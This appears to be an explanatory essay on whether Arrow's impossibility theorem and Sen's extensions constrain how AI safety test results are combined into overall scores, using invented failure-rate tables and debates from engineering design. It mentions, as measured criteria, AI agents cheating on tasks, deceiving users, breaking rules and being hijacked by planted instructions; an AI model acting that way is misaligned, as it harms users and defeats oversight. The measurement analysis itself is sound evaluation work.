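# Does Arrow's impossibility theorem apply to AI safety scores?

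## Safety scores and what Arrow's theorem says

A safety score is a number, grade or rank that sums up how an AI model behaved in tests meant to bring out bad behaviour. The tests usually cover several kinds of failure. Testers may ask a chatbot for help with a crime, watch whether it lies to its user, and give it a task it could finish faster by breaking a rule. Each kind of failure is a criterion, usually measured by a failure rate, which is the share of test runs in which the model failed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, lists how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In November 2026 the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

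A results table holds every model's score on every criterion. To reach a verdict such as "B is the safest of these models", an evaluator needs a scoring rule, a procedure that turns any admissible results table into an overall ranking. The rules in use take quite different inputs. The Risk Index, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced in late 2025, averages a model's scores on six tests of risky behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models by their rate of unsafe answers under each of several test conditions and gives each model its average rank. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, divides a model's percentage of unsafe answers by that of a reference system and converts the result into a grade. The grades run from "Poor", for at least three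 times the reference's percentage, to "Very Good", for at most half of it, with "Excellent" reserved for models whose own percentage is at most 0.1.

Arrow's impossibility theorem comes from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for merging individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of conditions, each of which looks reasonable. If criteria are treated as voters and models as candidates, the theorem seems to imply that every safety score must violate at least one of these conditions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) made a similar substitution for AI benchmarks in general, with tasks as the voters. They applied the theorem only to benchmarks that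 combine rankings and treated those that combine numerical scores separately. Failure rates are numerical scores, and the economist Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to Arrow's decision to leave such numbers out.

### Three models in a circle

The failure rates in the following table are invented. They describe no real system.

| Invented failure rates (per cent) | Complying with a harmful request | Deceiving the user | Breaking a rule |
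|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Model C | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The models rank in a different order in each column. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on harmful requests. It is B, C, A on deception and C, A, B on rule-breaking.

Suppose an evaluator treats the three criteria equally by giving each one vote. A has a lower failure rate than B on harmful requests and rule-breaking, so A ranks above B by two votes to one. B does better than C on harmful requests and deception, so B ranks above C. C does better than A on deception and rule-breaking, so C ranks above A. The three results form a cycle, so no model ranks first. A knockout, in which the winner of the first comparison meets the remaining model, wouldn't help because the overall winner depends on which pair meets first. If A meets B first, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first,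 B wins.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785, and they also occur in real test results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on a set of formal-logic questions by accuracy, response time and answer length. Majority voting across these criteria put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. These are old models and none of the criteria concerns safety, but the three rankings form the same pattern as the invented table. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Because they were searching for cycles, this result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how often three models picked at random would form one.

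### The theorem and its conditions

One might think that majority voting is simply a bad rule and that a cleverer one would do better. Arrow's theorem rules out a whole class of cleverer ones. It concerns any comparison of at least three models on at least two criteria, and it requires of a scoring rule that its output be a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that for any two models the ranking either places one above the other or declares a tie. Transitive means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The theorem states that no scoring rule with such an output satisfies all four of these conditions:

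- *Unrestricted domain.* Voters may rank the candidates in any order they like, and the procedure must still return a result. For safety scores: whatever order each criterion puts the models in, and however badly the orders conflict, the scoring rule must return an overall ranking.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every voter strictly prefers one candidate to another, that candidate ranks higher for the group. For safety scores: if one model has a lower failure rate than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
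- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or Arrow's independence condition. The group's order of two candidates depends only on how each voter orders those two. For safety scores: the overall order of two models depends only on which of them has the lower failure rate on each criterion, or whether they tie there.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No voter is such that, in every possible election, whatever candidate that voter strictly prefers to another also ranks higher for the group. For safety scores: there is no single criterion on which a lower failure rate guarantees a higher overall place in every results table, whatever the other criteria show.

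Arrow's independence condition is the least obvious of these. In the invented table, A's failure rates average 5 per cent and B's about 4.3, so B ranks above A on a plain average. If A's developer retrains it and its deception rate falls from 11 to 6 per cent, with every other number unchanged, A's average drops to about 3.3 and A overtakes B. A still does worse than B on deception and better on the other two criteria. The overall order has flipped even though the order on each criterion is the same, so averaging violates the condition. Arrow wrote the condition for ballots that contain only rankings, where the size of a gap could not matter anyway. Applying it to a table of failure rates means ignoring the size of the gaps.

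Each familiar rule fails at least one requirement. Majority voting meets all four conditions, but it can produce a circle like the one above instead of a transitive ranking. Averaging ranks always produces a ranking but violates independence, because a change in C's results can alter how many places lie between A and B. Ranking models by deception rate alone violates only non-dictatorship, and declaring all models tied in every table violates only weak Pareto. Arrow proved that no rule of this kind can meet all four conditions and always produce a transitive ranking.

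### Why the conditions clash

The proof uses the same pattern of orders as the invented table. It shows that any scoring rule that returns complete and transitive rankings and satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence must have a dictator.

A group of criteria is decisive if one model ranks above another overall whenever it does better on every criterion in the group, regardless of the other criteria. The group of all criteria is decisive because weak Pareto requires it. If the smaller group of harmful requests and deception is also decisive, B must rank above C overall, because B does better than C on both in the invented table. One criterion must then outweigh the other two on some pair of models. If A ranks above C, the harmful-requests criterion has outweighed the other two, because A does worse than C on deception and rule-breaking. If A does not rank above C, B must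 rank above A by transitivity, so deception has outweighed the other two criteria, on which B does worse than A.

A criterion that prevails over the others on one pair of models will decide every pair. Suppose harmful requests prevailed in ranking A above C. By independence, A ranks above C in every table where the criteria order those two models the same way. Some of these tables have C above B on every criterion, so weak Pareto puts C above B overall. Since A ranks above C and C above B, A ranks above B in those tables, however deception and rule-breaking order A and B. By independence again, A ranks above B in every table where it has the lower failure rate on harmful requests. Repeating the step for the other pairs of models makes harmful requests a dictator.

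The argument assumed a decisive group of two criteria, but the full set can be split in the same way to find a smaller decisive group, and the split can be repeated until a single decisive criterion is left. Every step relies on unrestricted domain, because the rule must handle every table used in the proof.

### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem allows an evaluator to rank the three invented models. No model in the table does better than another on all three criteria, so all 13 possible rankings, counting ties, satisfy weak Pareto. The other three conditions concern what a rule does across many tables, so no single ranking can violate them. An evaluator can test A, B and C once, average the failure rates and publish the order B, C, A (4.3, 4.7 and 5 per cent) without contradicting the theorem. Any objection has to be to the averaging rule, and has to point to what that rule would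 do with other results.

The theorem also does not apply when there are only two models. Without C in the table, majority voting ranks A above B by two criteria to one, and two models cannot form a circle. Okasha (2011) notes in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that with two options many rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, including majority rule. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could therefore ignore the theorem. Evaluators who publish rankings mostly cannot, because their lists are longer. Gray Swan, for example, reports cheating rates for 20 models. Comparing the models on a long list two at a time does not avoid the problem, because the circle in the invented table comes from such pairwise comparisons.

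### No acceptable rule, or too many

A common complaint about overall scores is that there is no right way to combine the results, which can mean either that more than one way is acceptable or that none is. Okasha, a philosopher of science, separated these two claims in a debate about how scientists choose between theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists share five criteria for a good theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) but that no unique algorithm combines them. Two scientists may agree on how simple and how accurate each theory is, yet rationally choose different theories because they weigh simplicity against accuracy differently. On Kuhn's view, then, many algorithms are acceptable, but Okasha observed that Arrow's theorem, applied to the same criteria, implies that none is. These conclusions are incompatible if "acceptable"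 means the same thing in each.

Kuhn's problem can arise for safety scores as easily as for scientific theories. Adding up the failure rates in the invented table with equal weights puts B first. Doubling the weight on broken rules puts C first, and quadrupling the weight on harmful requests that a model complied with puts A first. All three scoring rules return a complete and transitive ranking for every table, satisfy weak Pareto and have no dictator. The only one of Arrow's conditions they violate is independence, because they let the sizes of the failure rates affect the ranking. Anyone who thinks the sizes should matter will not accept that as a reason to reject the scoring rules, and will still have to choose among three that each rank a different model first.

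*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) combined real models' scores on nine measures of safety, security and privacy under six sets of weights, each meant for a different use, such as healthcare or writing code. Among the top 15 models, the leader changed in four of the six, and 27 per cent of the pairwise orders reversed from one set of weights to another. GPT-4o's best and worst ranks were 13 places apart. The broad tiers of models stayed fairly stable under random weights, though, so the choice of weights matters most between models with similar scores, which is where a buyer is most likely to want help.

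There are sensible reasons for choosing among the remaining rules, but they favor different ones. The maintainers of HELM, a suite of benchmarks for language models, first ranked models by mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats, because their tests used different scales. For HELM Capabilities in 2025 they used the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which rivals are in the comparison. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which recounts the change, gives a reason to prefer the win rate. A developer can move a model up a table of mean scores with large gains on a few tasks, but needs gains on many tasks to improve its win rate.

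Okasha explains why it matters which complaint is correct. If too many rules are acceptable, one can add conditions to narrow them down, or accept that reasonable people may use different rules. Neither response helps if no rule is acceptable, because adding conditions can't make a rejected rule acceptable. An evaluator would then have to give up one of Arrow's conditions or publish the failure rates without an overall ranking. With too many acceptable rules, the evaluator can still publish a ranking, but should tell readers which weights went into it and why.

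## Whether safety criteria can stand in for voters

Arrow's theorem is usually stated in terms of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) starts from a set of alternatives and some people whose preferences among them will inform a choice. A safety evaluator has only test results, so to apply the theorem, the evaluator has to treat each criterion's ranking of the models, from lowest failure rate to highest, as a voter's preferences.

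Calling a safety criterion a voter may be a play on words, since a column of percentages has no preferences. Whether that matters depends on which properties of a voter Arrow's proof uses.

### What the proof needs

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, each with a complete and transitive order of the candidates, and allows any combination of those orders. The proof doesn't depend on wishes, interests or rights, so anything that puts the candidates in such an order can count as a voter. Okasha relied on this when he applied the theorem to scientific theories, and Morreau's *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2014) lists several predecessors. Kenneth May in 1954 and Susan Hurley in 1985 explored what the theorem implies for how a single person forms preferences, and Arrow himself, with Hervé Raynaud, applied it to industrial decisions in 1986.

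Failure rates produce complete, consistent rankings more reliably than people do. Any two percentages are either equal or one is lower, and if A is lower than B and B is lower than C, then A is lower than C. People may have no preference to report. The engineer George Hazelrigg (2014), in *Not So Subtle Subtleties Regarding Preferences*, says he has none about the material in the cylinder walls of his car's engine. A criterion has this kind of gap only when some model hasn't been tested on it.

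Small differences in failure rate may be due to chance, so an evaluator might sensibly treat close rates as tied, but then a safety criterion can no longer always stand in for a voter. Suppose rates within six percentage points of each other count as tied. On harmful requests in the invented table, A (1 per cent) ties with B (2 per cent), and B ties with C (8 per cent), yet A beats C. That order is not transitive, and Arrow's theorem assumes a transitive order from every voter. This does little to avoid the theorem, however, because the scoring rule must also handle tables in which every gap is wider than six points, and the proof works as before on those tables.

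The theorem matters in practice because safety criteria sometimes disagree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the four rankings agreed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, with scores of 0.04 and 0.06. But both scored the maximum of 1.00 on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads can hijack it. Twelve models are too few to show that the criteria are unrelated, but reversals this large make the choice of scoring rule matter.

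### The dispute in engineering design

Engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether criteria can stand in for voters in Arrow's theorem. A design team often compares its options on criteria such as cost, strength and safety, then combines the results into an overall score for each design. *Impossible by design* (McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan, 2017) describes two camps. Hazelrigg and the philosopher Maarten Franssen hold that Arrow's theorem applies to every problem with several criteria or several decision-makers. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson hold that combining criteria is a different kind of task from combining people's preferences.

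Franssen's argument, published in 2005, can be set out like this:

1. Each criterion puts the designs in order, and these orders are all that a method for combining them may use.
2. The criteria may order the designs in any way whatever.
3. A sound method satisfies weak Pareto, Arrow's independence condition and non-dictatorship, and always returns a complete and transitive ranking.
4. By Arrow's theorem, no method can do all this, so there is no sound general method.

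*Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) points out that the voters in Hazelrigg's best-known argument, from 1996, are customers rather than criteria. Under some popular design methods, engineers try to maximise the satisfaction of customers as a group. Arrow's theorem implies that the customers' rankings of possible products may not combine into a coherent group ranking, so Hazelrigg concluded that there is no such thing as the group's satisfaction and that the methods are inconsistent. Scott and Antonsson answered that even when a design involves many people, the decision still depends on combining engineering criteria. Their answer does not refute Hazelrigg's argument about customers, because that argument never relied on criteria.

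Jacobs and colleagues therefore separate two tasks, combining people's preferences and combining measured performances. A hospital combines preferences if it asks five doctors to rank three chatbots and merges their rankings, and it combines performances if it averages the chatbots' failure rates. The two tasks are easy to confuse. In one design method, a team marks each design as better or worse than a reference design on every criterion. In a later exchange about this method, Hazelrigg maintained that it involves two votes, one with the engineers as voters, when the team agrees on the marks, and another with the criteria as voters, when the team combines them.

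The distinction between preferences and performances does not by itself exempt safety scores from the theorem. A lower failure rate is always better, so measured performances rank models just as preferences would, and Jacobs and colleagues accept that a version of the theorem holds for performances. The distinction does show, however, that a performance can be a number as well as a rank.

Franssen's conclusion rests on the premise that only rankings are available. *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (Scott and Antonsson, 1999) had rejected that premise six years earlier. Designers openly compare degrees across criteria, for instance when they judge that a large gain in strength is worth a small rise in cost. Voters' rankings don't contain the information needed to make such comparisons between voters.

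An example from Jacobs and colleagues shows that the winner can depend on whether a team adds up scores or ranks. A team scores three designs from 1 to 5 on yield, safety, controllability and revenue. Design A gets 5 for safety and design B gets 1, while B leads A by one point on each of the other three criteria. Adding the scores puts A first, by 14 to 13. If the team instead ranks the designs on each criterion, with three points for the best and one for the worst, B wins by 9 to 8. Ranking cuts A's lead on safety from four points to two but leaves each of B's leads at one point. Jacobs and colleagues present the reversal as a fault in adding up scores. That is defensible for their example, since nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. For failure rates, however, the example is a reason not to use ranks, because the difference between 2 and 11 per cent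 is a difference in how often a model failed, and ranking discards its size.

Weighing degrees on one criterion against degrees on another requires a further assumption, which Jacobs and colleagues think engineers are rarely entitled to make. One reason is that scores for a design at the concept stage are judgements about something nobody has built. That reason fails for AI models, which testers can run and whose failures they can count. Another is that trade-offs hold only within limits, because no saving in cost makes up for a product too weak to use. They add that people refuse to trade some moral values at all. These last two reasons seem to apply at least as strongly to safety criteria as to bridges and chemical plants. Converting every score to a common scale does not answer them, because the same doubts then apply to the conversion. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision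 Making* (2026) acknowledges that its method constructs a scale on which criteria are commensurable, rather than discovering one in the measurements.

Franssen accepts every premise of the argument. Scott and Antonsson deny that designers have only a ranking of the options on each criterion. Jacobs and colleagues agree that the argument would fail if designers could compare how well options meet different criteria, but they doubt that designers usually can.

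In their restatement of the theorem, Jacobs and colleagues word independence so that the overall order of two designs depends only on the performances of those two. This condition, which may be called score independence, is weaker than Arrow's because the order can also depend on the sizes of the performances. Averaging failure rates satisfies it, and independence was the only one of Arrow's conditions that averaging violated. The conditions as worded are therefore compatible, and the impossibility returns only if there is some limit on what the numbers mean. Jacobs and colleagues discuss such limits, but in a separate part of their article.

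McComb and colleagues take a middle position, in which the theorem applies only until the team agrees on its criteria. Before then, members disagree about which criteria matter and how to measure them, so they have to merge their opinions. This position seems half right. Agreement removes the human voters, but the criteria can still conflict, and Franssen's argument requires only that conflict. The agreed reference point and scale that they mention do help, because they give the team more than rankings to work with.

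Rejecting the argument doesn't show how to combine the scores. Hazelrigg compares two aeroplanes on ten attributes, each scored out of 10. One scores 7 on everything, for a total of 70. The other scores 10 on nine attributes and 0 on safety, because it crashes almost every time it flies, so its total is 90 even though nobody would board it. This objection doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, because it concerns a sum that misdescribes one person's preferences. Scott (1999), in *Formalizing negotiation in engineering design*, describes a range of rules that differ in how far strength on one goal can compensate for weakness on another, and argues that designers need the entire range. An evaluator who rejects Franssen's first premise will have to choose one of these rules.

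### Fairness to citizens and to criteria

Arrow's proof still works when safety criteria take the place of voters. Whether a safety score should meet Arrow's conditions is a separate question, one where it matters a great deal that criteria are not people.

The familiar defences of Arrow's conditions in elections appeal to what a community owes its members. A dictator would leave every other citizen without a say, and a procedure that could not handle certain ballots would limit the opinions citizens may hold. Nobody owes anything to a criterion, so an evaluator who ranks models by deception alone does no injustice to the criterion of rule-breaking. There may be good reasons not to rank models this way, but they can't be about fairness to the criteria. Scott and Antonsson, quoted in Gaertner's *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2018), reject dictatorship by one criterion as "not a rational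 solution", but they don't call it unfair. Someone who thinks that one kind of failure is incomparably worse than the rest could disagree with them without wronging anybody.

An election normally gives all voters the same weight, whereas Franssen observed that criteria would rarely be equally important. Arrow's theorem still applies to unequal criteria, because it rules out a dictator but doesn't require equal weights. Gaertner suggests that one could give an important criterion more weight by counting it more than once or by adding a closely related one. In the invented table, giving harmful requests two votes still leaves no transitive ranking, because A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie at two votes each. With three votes, harmful requests outweighs the other two criteria combined and becomes a dictator. No division of the votes yields a transitive ranking from this table unless one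 criterion has more than half of them.

The evaluator also decides who the voters are. An electorate exists before anyone counts the votes, and a government that struck off some citizens or gave others several ballots would commit a serious wrong. Evaluators routinely leave out some criteria and give others more weight, often rightly. The HELM results that Gordienko and colleagues analysed include two measures of efficiency and four of accuracy, which differ only in how much extra text or variation in formatting they allow. If each measure had one vote, accuracy would have four of the six votes simply because it was recorded in four ways. The choice of measures also affects how often majority voting gives a transitive ranking. It did so in every case with three accuracy measures, but in only about 81 per cent of cases with one accuracy measure and both efficiency measures.

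*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) averages two related measures of an agent's consistency before combining them with others, so that the pair doesn't get extra weight just because there are two of them. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and reports it separately, because an average would hide rare catastrophes. Both are reasonable ways to design a measurement, but doing the same to voters would mean merging two people's votes and taking away another person's.

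Dropping a criterion can still harm buyers. In the invented table, A comes last when all three criteria are averaged. If the evaluator drops deception, A comes first, with an average of 2 per cent against 4.5 for C and 5.5 for B. A developer who pressed for that change would be misleading buyers, and the buyers would be the ones with grounds to complain.

Different safety failures can harm different people, so fairness to those people can also bear on how much each criterion should count. Deception usually harms the model's user, help with a crime mostly harms third parties, and a broken rule may harm the company that set the task. A scoring rule that ignored one kind of failure might therefore neglect one group. But giving each criterion a vote is a poor way to be fair to these groups. It ignores how many people a failure affects and how badly it hurts them, and it would give a group more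 influence whenever an evaluator happened to test for the harms it faces in more than one way.

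## What Arrow's theorem assumes about information

Arrow gave his procedures only rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a person's utility "a psychic magnitude in his mind." If nobody can say how strongly one voter must prefer A to B to offset another's preference for B over A, there is no point in giving a procedure the strength of their preferences.

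A failure rate is not a mental state, so this reason doesn't apply to safety scores. The theorem may still apply to them, because numerical scores can be no more helpful than ranks when two criteria conflict. Sen worked out which comparisons between the numbers must be meaningful for them to help.

### Scores and what they mean

In 1970 Sen replaced the rankings in Arrow's input with numbers. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) describes a rule that takes a number for every combination of an option and a person, and uses all of them to rank the options. The numbers needn't be utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, interpret the framework as a way of making decisions with several objectives, so it also fits a table of models scored on several criteria. Sen thought the richer input mattered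 more for some tasks than for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, rankings may be enough for a voting method, but a planner who wants to judge which option is best may need more. A safety evaluator is also judging options, in this case models, and so may need more than rankings too.

A rule that uses numerical scores can also give results that depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so a rule that relied on the ratio would give different results on the two scales. Sen used invariance conditions to exclude such rules. An invariance condition lists the ways of re-expressing the scores that preserve their information, and requires the ranking to stay the same under all of them. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ by a positive linear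 map, which multiplies every score by a positive number and then adds a constant (here 1.8 and 32). If every such map preserves the information, the scores are on an interval scale.

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, says conditions of this sort make some types of information "inadmissible". The more ways a condition allows scores to be re-expressed, the less of the table's information a rule can use. D'Aspremont and Gevers give a formula for how much less. With three models, three criteria and no two scores alike, a rule that uses only the order of the models on each criterion can distinguish 216 tables, since each criterion can order the models in six ways. A rule that also uses which of two scores on different criteria is higher can distinguish 362,880.

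Roberts distinguishes information left out because it is meaningless from information that is meaningful but unavailable. If a company publishes only the order of the models on deception, the sizes of the gaps between them are unavailable, but better data would supply them. Comparing scores on two criteria that have no common unit is meaningless, and further testing won't produce such a unit.

The following table lists six invariance conditions. In the formulas, s is a model's score on one criterion and a is a positive number. The last column shows whether the impossibility holds when the rule must also satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, score independence and non-dictatorship.

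| Invariance condition | Permitted re-expressions | What keeps its meaning | Impossibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | Any increasing function of s, chosen separately for each criterion | The order of the models on each criterion | Yes |
| Interval, non-comparable | a × s + b, with a and b chosen separately for each criterion | The size of one gap relative to another on the same criterion | Yes |
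| Interval, common unit | a × s + b, with the same a for all criteria and b chosen separately | The size of one gap relative to another, across criteria | No |
| Ordinal, common levels | Any increasing function of s, the same for all criteria | Which of two scores is higher, across criteria | No |
| Ratio, non-comparable | a × s, with a chosen separately for each criterion | The ratio of two scores on the same criterion | No, if all scores are positive |
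| Absolute | None | The numbers themselves | No |

"Non-comparable" means that an evaluator may re-express the scores on one criterion without changing the others. An evaluator can add up the scores if the criteria share a common unit, and can rank the models by their worst score if the criteria share common levels. An absolute scale allows both. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that absolute scores are comparable even if no one has assumed that they are. If the numbers are fixed, an 11 on deception is a larger number than a 3 on rule-breaking, though this doesn't settle whether it matters more.

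### The two halves of Arrow's independence condition

Arrow's independence condition is equivalent to two conditions combined, score independence and invariance under the first line of the table (ordinal, non-comparable). Baccelli notes that this equivalence holds as long as the rule must handle every possible table of scores.

A rule that satisfies Arrow's condition also satisfies score independence and ordinal invariance. If A's scores are the same in two tables, and so are B's, each criterion orders the pair the same way in both tables. The rule therefore does too, so score independence holds. If an evaluator applies an increasing function to each criterion's scores, every criterion still orders every pair of models as before. The overall ranking therefore stays the same, so ordinal invariance holds.

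Suppose that a rule satisfies both halves, and that in two tables each criterion orders A and B the same way but with different scores. For each criterion, some increasing function maps the scores of A and B in the first table to their scores in the second. By ordinal invariance, applying each function to all of its criterion's scores in the first table does not change the ranking. The transformed table gives A and B the same scores as the second table, so by score independence the rule orders them the same way in both. The rule therefore orders A and B the same way in the first and second tables, as Arrow's condition requires.

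The usual defence of Arrow's condition is that C's results should have no bearing on whether A ranks above B. That is a good defence of score independence, but it gives no reason to ignore how far apart A and B are. D'Aspremont and Gevers observe that score independence, unlike Arrow's original condition, implies no invariance condition. Averaging failure rates violates only the ordinal half of Arrow's condition, which allows a ranking to use only the order of the scores. Defending that half requires a separate argument that the sizes of the scores mean nothing, and Arrow had such an argument for utilities.

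### Where the proof relies on ranks

The proof in the first section shows that in some table one criterion outweighs all the others on a pair of models, and then that this criterion decides every pair in every table. When averaging puts B above A in the invented table, deception likewise outweighs the other two criteria.

The next step uses the ordinal assumption to extend the verdict to every table in which each criterion ranks A and B in the same order as before, whatever the size of the gaps between their scores. Score independence extends it only to tables in which A still scores 1, 11 and 3, and B still scores 2, 2 and 9.

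The rest of the proof still works, but it proves much less. Suppose that C scored 1.5, 1 and 8 in the invented table, instead of 8, 5 and 1. C would then beat B on every criterion, so C would rank above B by weak Pareto and above A by transitivity. Deception would have outweighed the other two criteria for a second pair of models, A and C, but only with a gap of ten percentage points between them. A dictator has to prevail however small the gap, and an evaluator who averages could repeat the step forever without finding that a one-point gap on deception outweighs every gap elsewhere.

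### Why interval scores do not help

Arrow's impossibility still holds when the gaps between a criterion's scores are meaningful, if each criterion has its own zero and unit. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, score independence and non-dictatorship if its ranking must stay the same when any criterion's zero or unit changes.

The proof adapts the argument about the two halves. That argument needed, for each criterion, an increasing function that carries two scores to two other scores in the same order. A straight line can do this, because two points fix a line. Suppose that on some criterion A and B score p and q in the first table, and p′ and q′ in the second. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the constants, which one can write as follows when p and q differ:

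a = (p′ − q′) / (p − q)

b = p′ − a × p

The number a is positive because the criterion orders A and B the same way in both tables, so p − q and p′ − q′ have the same sign. The map sends p to a × p + b, which equals p′, and q to a × q + b, which equals p′ − a × (p − q) = q′. If p and q are equal, then p′ and q′ are equal too, and we can take a = 1 and b = p′ − p.

Suppose we apply such a map for each criterion to the whole first table. By interval invariance, the ranking stays the same. A and B now have their scores from the second table, so by score independence the rule orders them as it does there. The rule must therefore order A and B the same way in any two tables if each criterion orders them the same way in both. This is again Arrow's independence condition, so by his theorem the rule must violate one of his other conditions.

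The retraining example from the first section illustrates the proof. In the invented table, A, B and C score 11, 2 and 5 on deception, and retraining lowers A's score to 6. The map with a = 4/9 and b = 10/9 takes 11 to 6, leaves 2 unchanged and moves C's score from 5 to about 3.3. If deception has its own zero and unit, the new numbers carry the same information as the old ones, so the ranking must not change. Yet averaging moves A from last place to first, so it violates interval invariance. A rule that satisfied both interval invariance and score independence would have to rank A and B the same way before and after the retraining.

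Roberts explains why the extra information in an interval scale doesn't help. The scale lets an evaluator compare two gaps on the same criterion, but two different gaps involve at least three models. On deception, for instance, C's score is two-thirds of the way from A's to B's. Every positive linear map preserves that fraction, and Baccelli adds that an evaluator may compare it with the corresponding fraction on another criterion without assuming common units. But score independence forbids using C's score to rank A against B, and without C each criterion has only one gap, with no other to compare it to.

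The same example shows how the other conditions in the table avoid the impossibility. To present the retraining as a mere re-expression of the scores, an evaluator has to map 11 to 6 on deception while leaving every other score of A and B unchanged.

- With a common unit, this is impossible. The scores on harmful requests stay at 1 and 2, which forces a to be 1 on every criterion, and deception needs 4/9.
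- With common levels, one increasing function has to serve all three criteria. It would have to carry 11 to 6 and leave B's 9 on rule-breaking at 9, which reverses their order.
- On a ratio scale the evaluator may only multiply, and no single multiplier carries 11 to 6 and 2 to 2.

In all three cases, the rule may treat A's improvement on deception as new information and change the order of A and B because of it.

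### Scores with a lowest and a highest value

The proof has a gap when scores are bounded. Failure rates run from 0 to 100 per cent, and a linear map that keeps two models' scores in that range can push a third's outside it. In the invented table, multiplying the deception scores by 30 and subtracting 60 changes B's score from 2 to 0 and C's from 5 to 90, but it changes A's from 11 to 270, which is impossible for a failure rate. The invariance condition covers only tables of possible scores, so the proof can't apply it here.

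Score independence solves this problem. To compare B and C, we first change A's score on each criterion to something between theirs, for example 4 on deception. This doesn't affect the order of B and C, which depends only on their own scores. The map now takes A's 4 to 60. In general, a positive linear map that keeps two scores within the limits also keeps everything between them within the limits. After applying the map, we change A's scores to those in the second table, which again doesn't affect the order of B and C. Where B and C tie on a criterion, we give A the same score too, and the map only has to shift all three together. If there are more models, we treat each of them like A. Sen's theorem therefore still applies when scores have limits.

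### An overall score in place of a ranking

Sen's theorem concerns rules that return a ranking, whereas evaluators often publish an overall score. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that a rule could do no better even if its output, like its input, carried information about gaps. His conjecture covered the case in which both the individuals and society express their preferences by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, which are numerical scales that represent choices between gambles and are fixed up to a positive linear map.

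Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture by adding one axiom, continuity, and showed that the conjecture fails without it. Continuity means, roughly, that a small change in the individual scores should not make the overall scores jump. An evaluator could in principle escape the result by giving up continuity, but would then have to publish scores that can jump when one failure rate changes slightly. Hylland (1980), in a comment with the same title, also discussed invariance under positive linear transformations.

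### Real improvements and changes of scale

The retraining example is suspicious because A's developer really did reduce deception, yet the proof treats the result as if someone had only relabelled the scale. It can do this because Sen's framework records only the numbers. The rule therefore has to give the same result for any two tables with the same numbers, however those numbers came about.

Sen himself observed in 1977 that invariance conditions cannot distinguish a general rise in welfare from a smaller unit of measurement. Morreau and Weymark (2016) quote the passage at length in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* and illustrate the problem with two people and two options. Option x gives them welfare levels of 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. Suppose society prefers x because its total is larger. Then everyone's welfare really falls by half, to 20 and 35 under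 x and to 25 each under y. With people this badly off, society might reasonably give priority to the worst off and switch to y. If welfare has no natural unit, the invariance condition forbids the switch, because halving every number could also be a change of unit.

Their remedy is to give the rule the scales as well as the scores. Score independence then applies only to tables on the same scales, and invariance applies only when the scales change but the facts stay the same. This leaves much more freedom in choosing a rule. An evaluator could choose one scale for each criterion, convert all results to those scales and average them. Retraining A would then count as an improvement, and relabelling a scale would not affect the averages.

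With this remedy, the proof above no longer goes through. But the evaluator still has to choose which scales to use, and the choice affects the ranking. Measuring rule-breaking in units half as large doubles every score on that criterion, which has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight. In the invented table, that moves first place from B to C. If the choice of units is arbitrary, the winner is arbitrary too. Morreau and Weymark therefore seem to replace the impossibility with a choice of weights rather than remove the difficulty, though an evaluator may well prefer to have that choice.

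### Judges' ratings and latent traits

Many safety tests don't count failures. For example, a language model may rate each tested model from 1 to 10 on each criterion, with 10 the worst. If the steps between ratings are equal within each criterion, but a 7 for deception may mean something quite different from a 7 for rule-breaking, the ratings are interval scores without comparability, and Sen's theorem applies.

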